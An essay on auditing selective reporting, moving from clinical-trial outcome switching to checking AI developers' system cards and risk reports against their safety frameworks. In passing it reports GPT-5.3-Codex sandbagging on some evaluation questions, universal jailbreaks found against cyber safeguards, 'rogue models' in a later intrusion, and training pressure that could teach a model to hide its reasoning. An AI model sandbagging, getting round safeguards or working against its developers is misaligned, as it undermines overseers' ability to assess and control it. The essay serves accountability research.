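In 2009 Swaroop Vedula and colleagues used these documents to examine 21 company-funded trials of gabapentin for migraine, bipolar disorder and pain. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the primary outcomes in eight of the 12 published reports differed from those in the protocols. The published trials had 21 planned primary outcomes, of which six were missing from the reports and four had become secondary outcomes. The reports listed 28 primary outcomes, 12 of them new. Whenever the planned primary outcome was not statistically significant, the company had either not reported the trial in full or changed the outcome.

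Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012) examined motive in *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, for which they reviewed more than 20,000 pages of company documents. A 1996 marketing assessment for migraine advised against seeking FDA approval because the patent would expire soon after. Instead, it recommended a "publication strategy" of running trials and publishing the results "if positive". In emails about another trial, staff discussed how to spin its findings.

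The history of one trial, Study 945-224, shows how several methods could combine. The company had a report of its negative findings in February 2000 but did not submit an article until March 2002. One journal rejected the article, and reviewers at the next also criticised it. Meanwhile, a medical writing firm had drafted a review article around a list of "key messages". The review appeared in January 2003. It pooled the trial with four others and claimed that gabapentin worked overall, so a reader could have found the trial in print without learning that its own findings were negative.

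Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors and pointed out that the 2009 study derived from a report written for the litigation, according to ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*. Gordh, Jensen and Kalso (2010) also objected in *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin*, defending a trial they had run. There was a real conflict of interest, since Kay Dickersin, the senior author, had prepared an expert report for the plaintiffs, and three of the 2012 paper's authors worked at a law firm. This conflict matters most for the judgements about spin. The counts of changed outcomes are easier to trust because many of the documents are in a public archive, where others can repeat the comparison.

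The court documents establish intent for one drug, which lawyers had sued over because they already suspected fraud, so the documents cannot show how often companies behave this way. Chan's broader sample suggests that many switched outcomes have more mundane causes.

### Whether the practice has declined

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the FDA comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The agency had judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% in the older group by the paper's count. Six were never published. The other two appeared only in an article that combined their data, departed from the original plan for handling dropouts, and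 reported a positive result.

The exaggeration of the drugs' benefits halved, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But the improvement varied by drug. Five of the six unpublished trials were of vilazodone, while nothing was missing or misreported for the two newest drugs.

Registration may explain some of the difference. The paper lists registry numbers for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 were published in some form. It gives none for the other eight, six of which remained unpublished. This fits the idea that companies find it harder to leave a trial unpublished once the public knows it exists, but the trials without numbers may also have been older or less important to the company. Turner and colleagues think policy changes played a major part, including a 2007 US law that made registration compulsory for many trials. They add that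 lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway. Five other recent studies they review also found at least partial progress, in areas such as children's medicine and heart disease.

Progress on switched outcomes is harder to see. COMPare found a missing primary outcome in 19% of trials. The median in a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies was higher, at 31%, but that figure includes other kinds of discrepancy. Goldacre and colleagues saw little evidence of strong overall improvement. Hiding an entire trial seems to have become harder, but researchers who publish one can still choose which of its outcomes to report without much fear of correction.

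### What an audit needs

Auditors need a single, dated, public plan. In the COMPare sample, 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began. For the blood pressure trial, the auditors found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from about the same period. When there are several plans, authors can usually point to one that matches what they reported.

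The plan must also define its outcomes precisely. *Evidence that multiplicity in outcome definitions could introduce selective outcome reporting*, by Fusco, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, lists five elements that ClinicalTrials.gov recommends for defining an outcome. For a depression trial, they might be the domain (depression), the measure (a particular questionnaire), the metric (change since the start), the method of aggregation (the average for each group) and the time (week eight). If a plan lists only "improvement in depression", the researchers can choose the other four elements after seeing the data.

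Readers also need to know which patients' results count. Vedula, Li and Dickersin (2013), in *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*, found six definitions of an "intention-to-treat" analysis in the gabapentin documents. None matched the standard definition, which includes every patient in the group they were assigned to. For one trial, the company's report listed 42 patients as having entered, while the article listed 25, and the researchers could find no explanation.

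Requiring researchers to declare changes to their plan protects honest researchers as well as readers. Without such a rule, auditors would have to either treat every change as suspect or judge the reason given for each one. Under CONSORT's rule, they only need to check whether the article mentions the change. The rule works best if it covers every change made after the trial starts, because outsiders can seldom verify a claim that a change was made before anyone had seen the results.

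Finally, someone must be required to respond when an audit finds a discrepancy. *JAMA* told the COMPare team that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who oversee registries. The *New England Journal* said interested readers could compare the documents, and *The Lancet* left the replies to the trialists. After the team had sent 58 letters, the journals had formally corrected the outcomes of one trial, in the *BMJ*. By contrast, companies give the FDA their planned analyses because they need its approval to sell a drug.

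## Checking AI safety reports against the tests developers promised

An outsider can check an AI developer's system card or risk report against its safety framework, roughly as the COMPare team checked journal articles against trial protocols. The developer's documents are public, so the outsider needs no access to the model or to anyone inside the company.

### The steps

The auditor first finds and saves the version of the framework that was in force when the company released the model. Developers host these documents on their own websites and can replace them at any time. If a company has since dropped a promise, its card will look compliant to anyone who compares it with the newer version.

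The auditor then lists every promise that applies to the model, along with any conditions. A promise may concern a test, a safeguard, or a threshold (a level of danger at which the company must act). Next, the auditor searches the card for each promise and gives it one of four marks. "Reported" means the card contains the result or describes the safeguard, even if the news is bad. "Changed with notice" means the company did something different and said so, while "changed silently" means it did something different without saying so. "Absent" means the card has nothing on the subject.

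Finally, the auditor asks the developer about every promised test that is missing from the report or was changed without explanation. The most useful question is whether the company ran the test.

### A worked audit

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) is convenient to compare with OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), which covers a new model that writes software.

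The framework covers three dangerous abilities: helping make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research ("self-improvement"). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology and in cybersecurity, and it was the first model treated as High in cybersecurity.

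Twelve of the framework's promises apply to this release and are ones that a reader can look for in the card:

| Promise | What the card contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry tests | Four tests | Reported |
| Cybersecurity tests | Three tests | Reported |
| Self-improvement tests | Two tests | Reported |
| Outside tests of abilities, where feasible | Findings from a security company and a US government centre | Reported |
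| Testing a version that almost never refuses | Refusal rates, and how OpenAI allowed for them | Changed with notice |
| Allowing for deliberate underperformance | No mention of any allowance | Absent |
| Safeguards against cyber misuse | Description and test results | Reported |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Statement that earlier models' safeguards still apply | Reported |
| Security against theft of the model | General description | Reported |
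| Outside attempts to break safeguards, where feasible | A successful attempt by the UK AI Security Institute | Reported |
| Reasons for the release decision | Remaining risks and why OpenAI accepted them | Reported |
| Safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use | Statement that the framework does not require them here | Changed with notice |

Of the twelve promises, nine were reported, two were changed with notice, one was absent and none were changed silently. Another auditor might count differently. For example, the biological safeguards barely qualify as reported because the card does not describe them.

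Much of what OpenAI reported was unfavourable. People it had recruited to attack one of its main cyber safeguards found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a safeguard on a whole range of requests. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours.

Refusals are an example of a declared change from the promised tests. A model that refuses to answer a test question may still be able to answer it, so the framework calls for testing a version that rarely refuses. On one biology test, GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 8.3% of the time. OpenAI disclosed this and explained that it counts such responses as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

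The absent item concerns sandbagging, when a model does worse on a test than it could. The framework's suggested response is to find a test that overcomes the problem, or to assume a score at the high end of what the model might really achieve. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. This makes little difference in biology, where OpenAI already assumed a High level of ability. It could matter more for self-improvement, the only category where OpenAI ruled out High. The model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on one of the two self-improvement tests, and the card does not discuss whether sandbagging might be why. An auditor would have to ask OpenAI about this, since it may have checked for sandbagging without mentioning it, or decided that sandbagging on biology questions was irrelevant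 to research tasks.

A close reading also turns up careless errors. The passage on security refers to protecting ChatGPT agent, an earlier product. Elsewhere, the text says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved a hacking exercise, but the results table shows that it failed and GPT-5.2-Codex passed. Neither error helps OpenAI, and a mismatch is often just a mistake.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The last row of the table, on safeguards against misalignment, became the subject of a public dispute. These safeguards are meant to stop a model that works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If so, OpenAI may have broken SB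 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the card, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, that internal experts agreed, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous.

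The Midas Project's reading of the framework seems more natural than OpenAI's. The framework lists the risks of each threshold in one column and the required safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity, the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the risk column, where OpenAI describes a model that could get round its technical restraints. The safeguard column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without that condition. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a safeguard should be read together with the risk it addresses, but the cybersecurity requirement would then add little, because a separate table already calls for a misalignment report when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the same version, also describes cybersecurity as the only category that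 triggers safeguards against misalignment.

The evidence on whether the model had long-range autonomy is mixed. OpenAI admits in the card that it has no robust test for this and relies on proxies such as TerminalBench, but the card gives no TerminalBench score or cut-off. The US government's testers found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one outside benchmark, and in other tests by the same evaluator it often asked for hints or gave up. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

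OpenAI disclosed the most important fact in this case. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the event, and it stated in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. An audit on COMPare's rules would pass this item because OpenAI declared the change. Declaring it let outsiders see the problem but did not put the safeguards in place. Trialists who change an outcome change what they report, whereas OpenAI's clarification changed what it had to do. OpenAI made that clarification in the same document that announced the model.

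No ruling on the allegation appears to have followed. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time. In July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). These were later models, so their behaviour cannot show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do. In November the attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) presents this as a case about cybersecurity incidents, so the court may never have to interpret the disputed wording.

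*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments the company had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a document much more easily than whether its safeguards are adequate.

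### Anthropic's rewritten thresholds

Companies can also change a threshold before they report against it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. In the preceding weeks, it had rewritten two of the thresholds it uses to judge its models. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), records both changes in a dated log.

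One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that automates AI research. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of past progress into one. According to Anthropic's policy page (2026), readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress.

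On 8 July Anthropic revised the threshold again. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

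If progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, and the tools restore that pace, then AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been. The threshold is still not met, because the overall rate has not risen. The earlier wording left this case unclear. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace might simply continue.

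The other threshold concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Since 26 May it has applied to a model that can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could complete work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The only explanation in the log is that the new wording better tracks the threat Anthropic is concerned about.

Because Anthropic declared these changes and keeps its old policies online, readers can judge the evidence in the August report against both the old and new thresholds. If the change had been silent, someone comparing the latest policy with the latest report would find no discrepancy. A company hiding that a model had crossed a threshold would also have little reason to announce that it had changed the threshold, so a declared change is weak evidence of a withheld finding.

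The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new weapons threshold considers only one of the ways in which a model could help. thezvi also complains that companies are too ready to adjust thresholds in general, and expects that if a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, the developer would rewrite the threshold or find another way round it. Setting thresholds in advance was meant to bind people who would later be in a hurry to release something and could easily persuade themselves that a result did not count. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending. The July revision took effect one week before the end of the report's coverage period. That timing explains why a declaration may not satisfy a sceptic,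 though it does not show that any model had crossed the old threshold.

In 2024 Anthropic also reported four failures to follow the policy during its first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it then loosened one of the rules by extending the testing interval from three months to six. The current policy promises a review by an outside party about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

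The policy also requires each risk report to discuss notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had run contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web. Outsiders could not have discovered this by comparing public documents.

### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

The audit of GPT-5.3-Codex found no silent changes, but it could hardly have detected one in the tests. OpenAI promises in its framework to run "capability evaluations" in each category but doesn't name them, so it could replace a hard test with an easy one and still keep its promise. An auditor would have to compare the card with earlier ones to notice. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in October 2024. It argued that fixed tests may miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that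 its best tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. These reasons are sensible, but the change leaves auditors with much less to check.

A developer that names a test in advance can still choose how to score it. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, a model passes an exercise if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have about an 81% chance of passing (1 − 0.9^16). With a single attempt, it would have a 10% chance. OpenAI's scoring rule is the cautious one, since it makes the model look more dangerous. But the framework does not require this rule, and a developer could choose one after seeing the results.

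Promises to act can be just as loose. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company paused only internal activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and described its measures as a way to continue development safely.

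An auditor would struggle to prove that this broke the promise. The framework does not explain whether being unable to rule out a level counts as reaching it, although OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because of the same doubt. The halt also ends once the company has specified the safeguards, which may take much less time than building them. And the definition of Critical refers to exploits "of all severity levels", wording that Nolan reports even Johnston concedes leaves room for dispute.

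Developers can also rewrite their frameworks at any time. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. A clinical trial's registry entry can change too, but an independent database keeps the earlier versions. AI developers keep their own archives, and outsiders depend on those archives unless someone else has saved a copy.

A trial also has a fixed start and end, whereas companies test a model many times while they are still changing it, so different results in one card may come from different versions. For example, the people who attacked GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber safeguards worked with earlier models, a difference that OpenAI disclosed and thought unlikely to be significant. COMPare could also calculate how often authors switched outcomes because it covered 67 trials, but an audit of one card cannot show how often developers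 break their promises.

### Registering AI evaluations in advance

Some of these problems would shrink if developers had to register their tests with an independent body before running them. A useful entry would name the test, the model version, the number of attempts and the result that would count as dangerous. Auditors could then tell a dropped test from one the developer never planned.

Proposals so far would not commit developers to a plan for testing their models. *AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, recommends that governments keep databases of the most advanced models, and that developers report each model before releasing it to the public. Each entry would show that a model exists and give details such as its size and the computing power and data used to train it.

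*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* comes closer, though it is about research experiments in general. It warns that a registry would need considerable support from researchers, and that some results are too dangerous to publish. If researchers registered an experiment and then published nothing, their silence might reveal too much, but that silence is also the main reason registration would help someone looking for withheld findings. As a compromise, developers could deposit their plans with an outside body that kept the dangerous details secret but confirmed which tests had produced no published result.

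Neither proposal appears to have led to a working register of developers' evaluation plans.

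## Comparing reports across model versions and companies

Without a public register of planned tests, outsiders can use a developer's earlier reports, or its rivals' reports, as a rough guide to what a new report should contain. They have reason to ask why a new system card omits a test that appeared in the last one, or a test that every other large developer reports. Companies also revise documents after publishing them, so an old copy may be worth comparing with the current one.

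### Tests that disappear between versions

An outsider can list the tests in a company's older and newer reports, match them up, and look for an explanation of any missing from the newer one. A dropped test is more suspicious than one the company has never reported, because the company evidently knows how to run it and once thought the result worth publishing. But companies also drop tests that cost too much, or that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from another.

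The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* explains why the company did not repeat an earlier trial on its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. In that trial, people spent two days drafting a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, while a control group with only the internet scored 25%. The first score is about 2.5 times the second, just under the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the threshold for its stronger safeguards. The report's entry for Opus 4.6 repeats the Opus 4 result and notes that Anthropic did not run the trial again. Anthropic reserves this expensive trial for weaker models, where the result could decide which safeguards the model gets, and Opus 4.6 already had the stronger ones.

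This explanation is plausible, but Opus 4 had come close to the threshold, and readers cannot tell whether the newer model would have exceeded it, or by how much.

The same list of results could also mislead a hurried reader because, where another model had scored higher on a test, Anthropic gave that model's score instead. For example, the 0.89 listed for Opus 4.6 on one virology task is Sonnet 4.5's score. The substitution makes Anthropic's models look more dangerous, so it can hardly be an attempt to hide anything, but a chart of progress that used these figures would be wrong.

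Safeguards can also disappear between reports. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic listed "offline classifiers", programs that look for attempts to get round its filters but don't have to work in real time. By the following February it had "de-emphasized" them because it had not found them useful enough to prioritise. It disclosed this in a list of changes since the earlier report, so readers didn't have to find it themselves.

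### The missing card for GPT-5.4 Pro

Sometimes an older document that few people remember explains a gap. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version for difficult tasks. The system card covered only Thinking. Two researchers then wrote on an online forum that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety evaluations, although it was probably the best model in the world at some tasks that could be dangerous. They believed the same had happened with GPT-5.2 Pro. They had noticed the gap after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on that model instead of the cheaper Thinking version. It did much better than they expected, and they could find no published result to compare with theirs.

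Readers soon pointed the researchers to earlier statements by OpenAI. When the company released o3-pro, it said the underlying model was the same as o3, so o3's system card applied. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explained that the Pro version was the ordinary model with a setting that uses extra computing power to reason in parallel. It considered the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" for Pro's and did not repeat the tests. The researchers apologised and corrected their post.

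They still kept their recommendations, with good reason. According to the same GPT-5 card, OpenAI had made an exception for biology and tested the Pro version because the extra computing power could raise scores and the model was already near the High threshold. No public document showed whether OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro or had decided that it didn't need to. Critics of the o3-pro release had already argued that a company that skips a full assessment should say so.

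The original post wrongly took a missing card as a sign that the company had done no relevant testing. OpenAI had tested the underlying model, and its general policy was not to repeat most of that work. The policy may be too lax, since the setting is meant to make the model perform better, but a company can't hide results from tests it didn't run. Before accusing a company of concealment, outsiders should therefore search several generations of its cards, then check whether an explanation given for an old model still holds for the new one.

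### Comparisons between companies

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. They looked only at chemistry and biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). They checked how each benchmark was reported against STREAM, a list of details that an outside expert would need to interpret a result, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the scores of human experts. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers made separate assessments, then all three settled any disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

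Up to 23 items on the checklist can apply to a single benchmark. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied to one benchmark, but only eight of 22 for another. For their best-documented benchmarks, Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 and Google's met five of 19. Across all the reports, Reed and colleagues counted 16 items that at least one company had met, eight of them in full. So the companies could have filled many of the gaps by following one another's examples.

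None of the three met the other seven items. For example, no report gave a sample question, described in full how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or specified what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. A reader who only compared the companies with each other would have missed these gaps, because all three left out the same information.

STREAM came out after all three reports, so these counts don't show that any company ignored a standard. McCaslin had also led the work on the checklist, so the team was partly applying its own idea of good reporting. The team also deliberately chose companies that were already among the most open, while some others had published no report for their leading models.

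Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. One of these comparisons, on a virology test, is only approximate because the experts took a harder version. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported the human score for that test, so an outsider could tell that the figure was available to Google, but not why Google left it out.

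The other example concerns the same virology test. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version that required them to choose one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden a real improvement in a dangerous ability. Two facts count against the suspicion that OpenAI chose it for that reason. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report had come out, and OpenAI had clearly explained a change of format for another test in the same report.

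Companies also differ in whether they test a model before or after adding safeguards. Without safeguards, a test measures what the model could do for someone who got past them. With safeguards, it measures whether they work. If a company publishes only the second kind, readers can't tell ignorance from refusal. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research group FAR.AI, described what companies had reported for several models, most of them from 2024:

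| Model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | No |

Meta is harder to classify because, for Llama 3.1, it said only that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious people could do.

Bowen and colleagues then tried to fill in some of the missing results themselves. They could not get models without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They also rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the chemistry scores would have thought the two models equally worrying.

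The post also shows how quickly such comparisons go out of date. On 17 July 2025, it described OpenAI as still promising a system card for o3, which the company had published on 16 April, so anyone who relied on the post would have wrongly reported the card as missing.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger survey, covering 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored their reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more thoroughly. But they could not fill every gap,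 because only a developer has authoritative information on matters such as where its data came from or what training cost.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who explained the decline by saying that companies tend to treat these disclosures as a low priority unless they help to sell the product or a regulator demands them. The decline could also reflect companies hiding results that had got worse, which developers may be less willing to admit to an interviewer. Still, a survey of published reports alone could not have distinguished between these explanations.

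Comparisons like these need only public documents and a scoring guide, and other researchers can repeat them and dispute individual marks. They reveal gaps well but rarely show why the information is missing. A fixed questionnaire helps a little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project, assesses companies on 100 indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists seven possible sources of training data alongside the company's own description of what it uses. If a company has seen such a list and leaves one source out of its answer, readers can reasonably take that as a denial, which they can't do when a system card never mentions the subject.

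### The contractor filter gap

The unfiltered contractor chats that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 exposed a serious error in its earlier reports. Anthropic protects its more capable models with classifiers, programs that block answers useful for making a biological weapon. Some customers with a legitimate need can use the models without them. In May 2025, Anthropic said it manually checked whether these users' organisations were legitimate and how they protected their information. In February 2026, it added that one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, that people with US security clearances could use a separate government version, and that other exemptions covered "a few hundred total users". It rated the risk from its models in making known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

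In fact, about 50,000 more people had been using the models without the classifiers. They worked for outside companies that Anthropic paid to supply human feedback for training, and those companies, not Anthropic, had vetted them. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers ran on none of the roughly 133 million exchanges these contractors generated. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of the messages that the classifiers would have flagged.

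Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. But it admitted that its February report had not considered the feedback platforms, and it raised its risk rating for that period from very low to low.

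According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis on rud.is, Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report. So the report was wrong, but the company was not concealing anything. Comparing it with the May 2025 report would not have revealed the error, because Anthropic wrote both under the same mistaken belief. When two reports from the same company agree, the second adds little support to the first unless someone has rechecked the facts in between.

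The months after February are less clear. The filters were running by April, which suggests that someone at Anthropic knew about the problem by then, but the company did not publish it until 14 August. The problem was probably a withheld negative finding for some of that time, even if staff were still searching the transcripts and always intended to publish.

A reader comparing the ratings in the two reports could easily confuse this correction with another change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating described the present, and Anthropic did not say that its February rating had been wrong. The category's name also changed, from "sabotage" in February to "Misalignment in high-stakes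 settings" on the contents page of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

The August report also corrected other beliefs. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish a model for the reasoning it writes before answering, because doing so could teach the model to hide what it is doing. The company had thought it had removed almost every way for that reasoning to influence training, but it kept finding more. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated that the problem affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for a later model, Mythos Preview.

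Admissions like these can't show that a company has published its worst findings. thezvi thought the report was moderately good news overall, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out anything worse. Anthropic had given its Mythos 5 model access to internal records and asked it to look for omissions in a draft. The company published the resulting review, which criticised it for fully redacting an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have described the incident in general terms.

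Corrections also distort comparisons between companies. No rival has published anything similar about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web. The others may have no such gap, or they may have one without knowing it, as Anthropic did in February. Ranking companies by admitted failures would penalise Anthropic, the only one known to have looked for such a gap.

### Tracking silent edits

Companies can also change a web page without announcing it. If an outsider has a dated copy of the old version, software can mark every difference in seconds, although someone still has to decide which ones matter.

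Most changes between versions will be harmless. A typical one is in Anthropic's Transparency Hub, where the company describes how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. A heading that read "Responsible Scaling Policy" in the copy last updated on 28 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) also mentions a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in the copy updated on 23 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The addition probably reflects new legal duties, since Anthropic said in its February risk report that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The date at the top of the page shows that Anthropic has updated it, but a reader needs the older copy to see that this heading has changed.

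A deletion can reveal more than a gap. If a company removes a bad result, the old copy proves that the company had one, which outsiders can seldom establish from a gap alone. If it removes a reassuring sentence, it may have learned that the sentence was false, but it may also have moved the sentence to another page, or a lawyer may have thought it promised too much. An outsider who finds such a deletion should check the company's other documents for the same claim before asking why it was removed.

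Even when a company announces an edit, critics need to know which version they are reading. One critic doubted that Anthropic met its own standard for protecting its models from theft, given the access that employees of its computing suppliers might have. Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, replied that an update of 14 May 2025 had dealt with the concern. That update had narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

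## Statistical signs of selective reporting

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on how they turned out. If researchers do this often enough, the published results form patterns that full reporting would rarely produce. Statisticians have developed tests for such patterns in medicine, psychology and economics. The tests use only published numbers, but most need far more of them than a system card contains.

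### Tests from other sciences

In a funnel plot, small studies scatter more widely than large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel unless small, disappointing studies are missing. The plot requires at least ten or so studies of the same effect, in a range of sizes, with a standard error for each (a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved the result). Even then, it can fail to show a large gap, as it did for the antidepressants with 23 missing trials. It can also look lopsided when no studies are missing, if small studies differ from large ones in some other way, such as treating sicker patients.

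An excess-significance test checks whether more studies found an effect than would be expected. If 20 studies each had a 50% chance of detecting an effect, about ten should have found it, and 18 or more would find it only about once in 5,000 times. The test requires a good estimate of each study's chance of detecting the effect, which depends on the study's size and the true size of the effect.

A simpler check is to count positive results. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined research on using machine learning to simulate fluids. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad experimental results, 220 mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology that suggests what full reporting might look like. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% had positive results,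 compared with 44% of 71 papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome.

Bunching tests look for results that fall just on the convenient side of a threshold. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes an analysis that found unexpectedly many psychology results with p-values just below 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The most common bunching test, the caliper test, counts the results in a narrow band on each side of the threshold. If 40 results fall within the two bands, about 20 should be on each side, and chance would put 30 or more on the convenient side only about 0.1% of the time. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) applied this test to research on pupils' progress and found little sign of bunching. But the paper points out that studies with millions of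 observations reach significance without any manipulation, so the test can't detect selective reporting among them.

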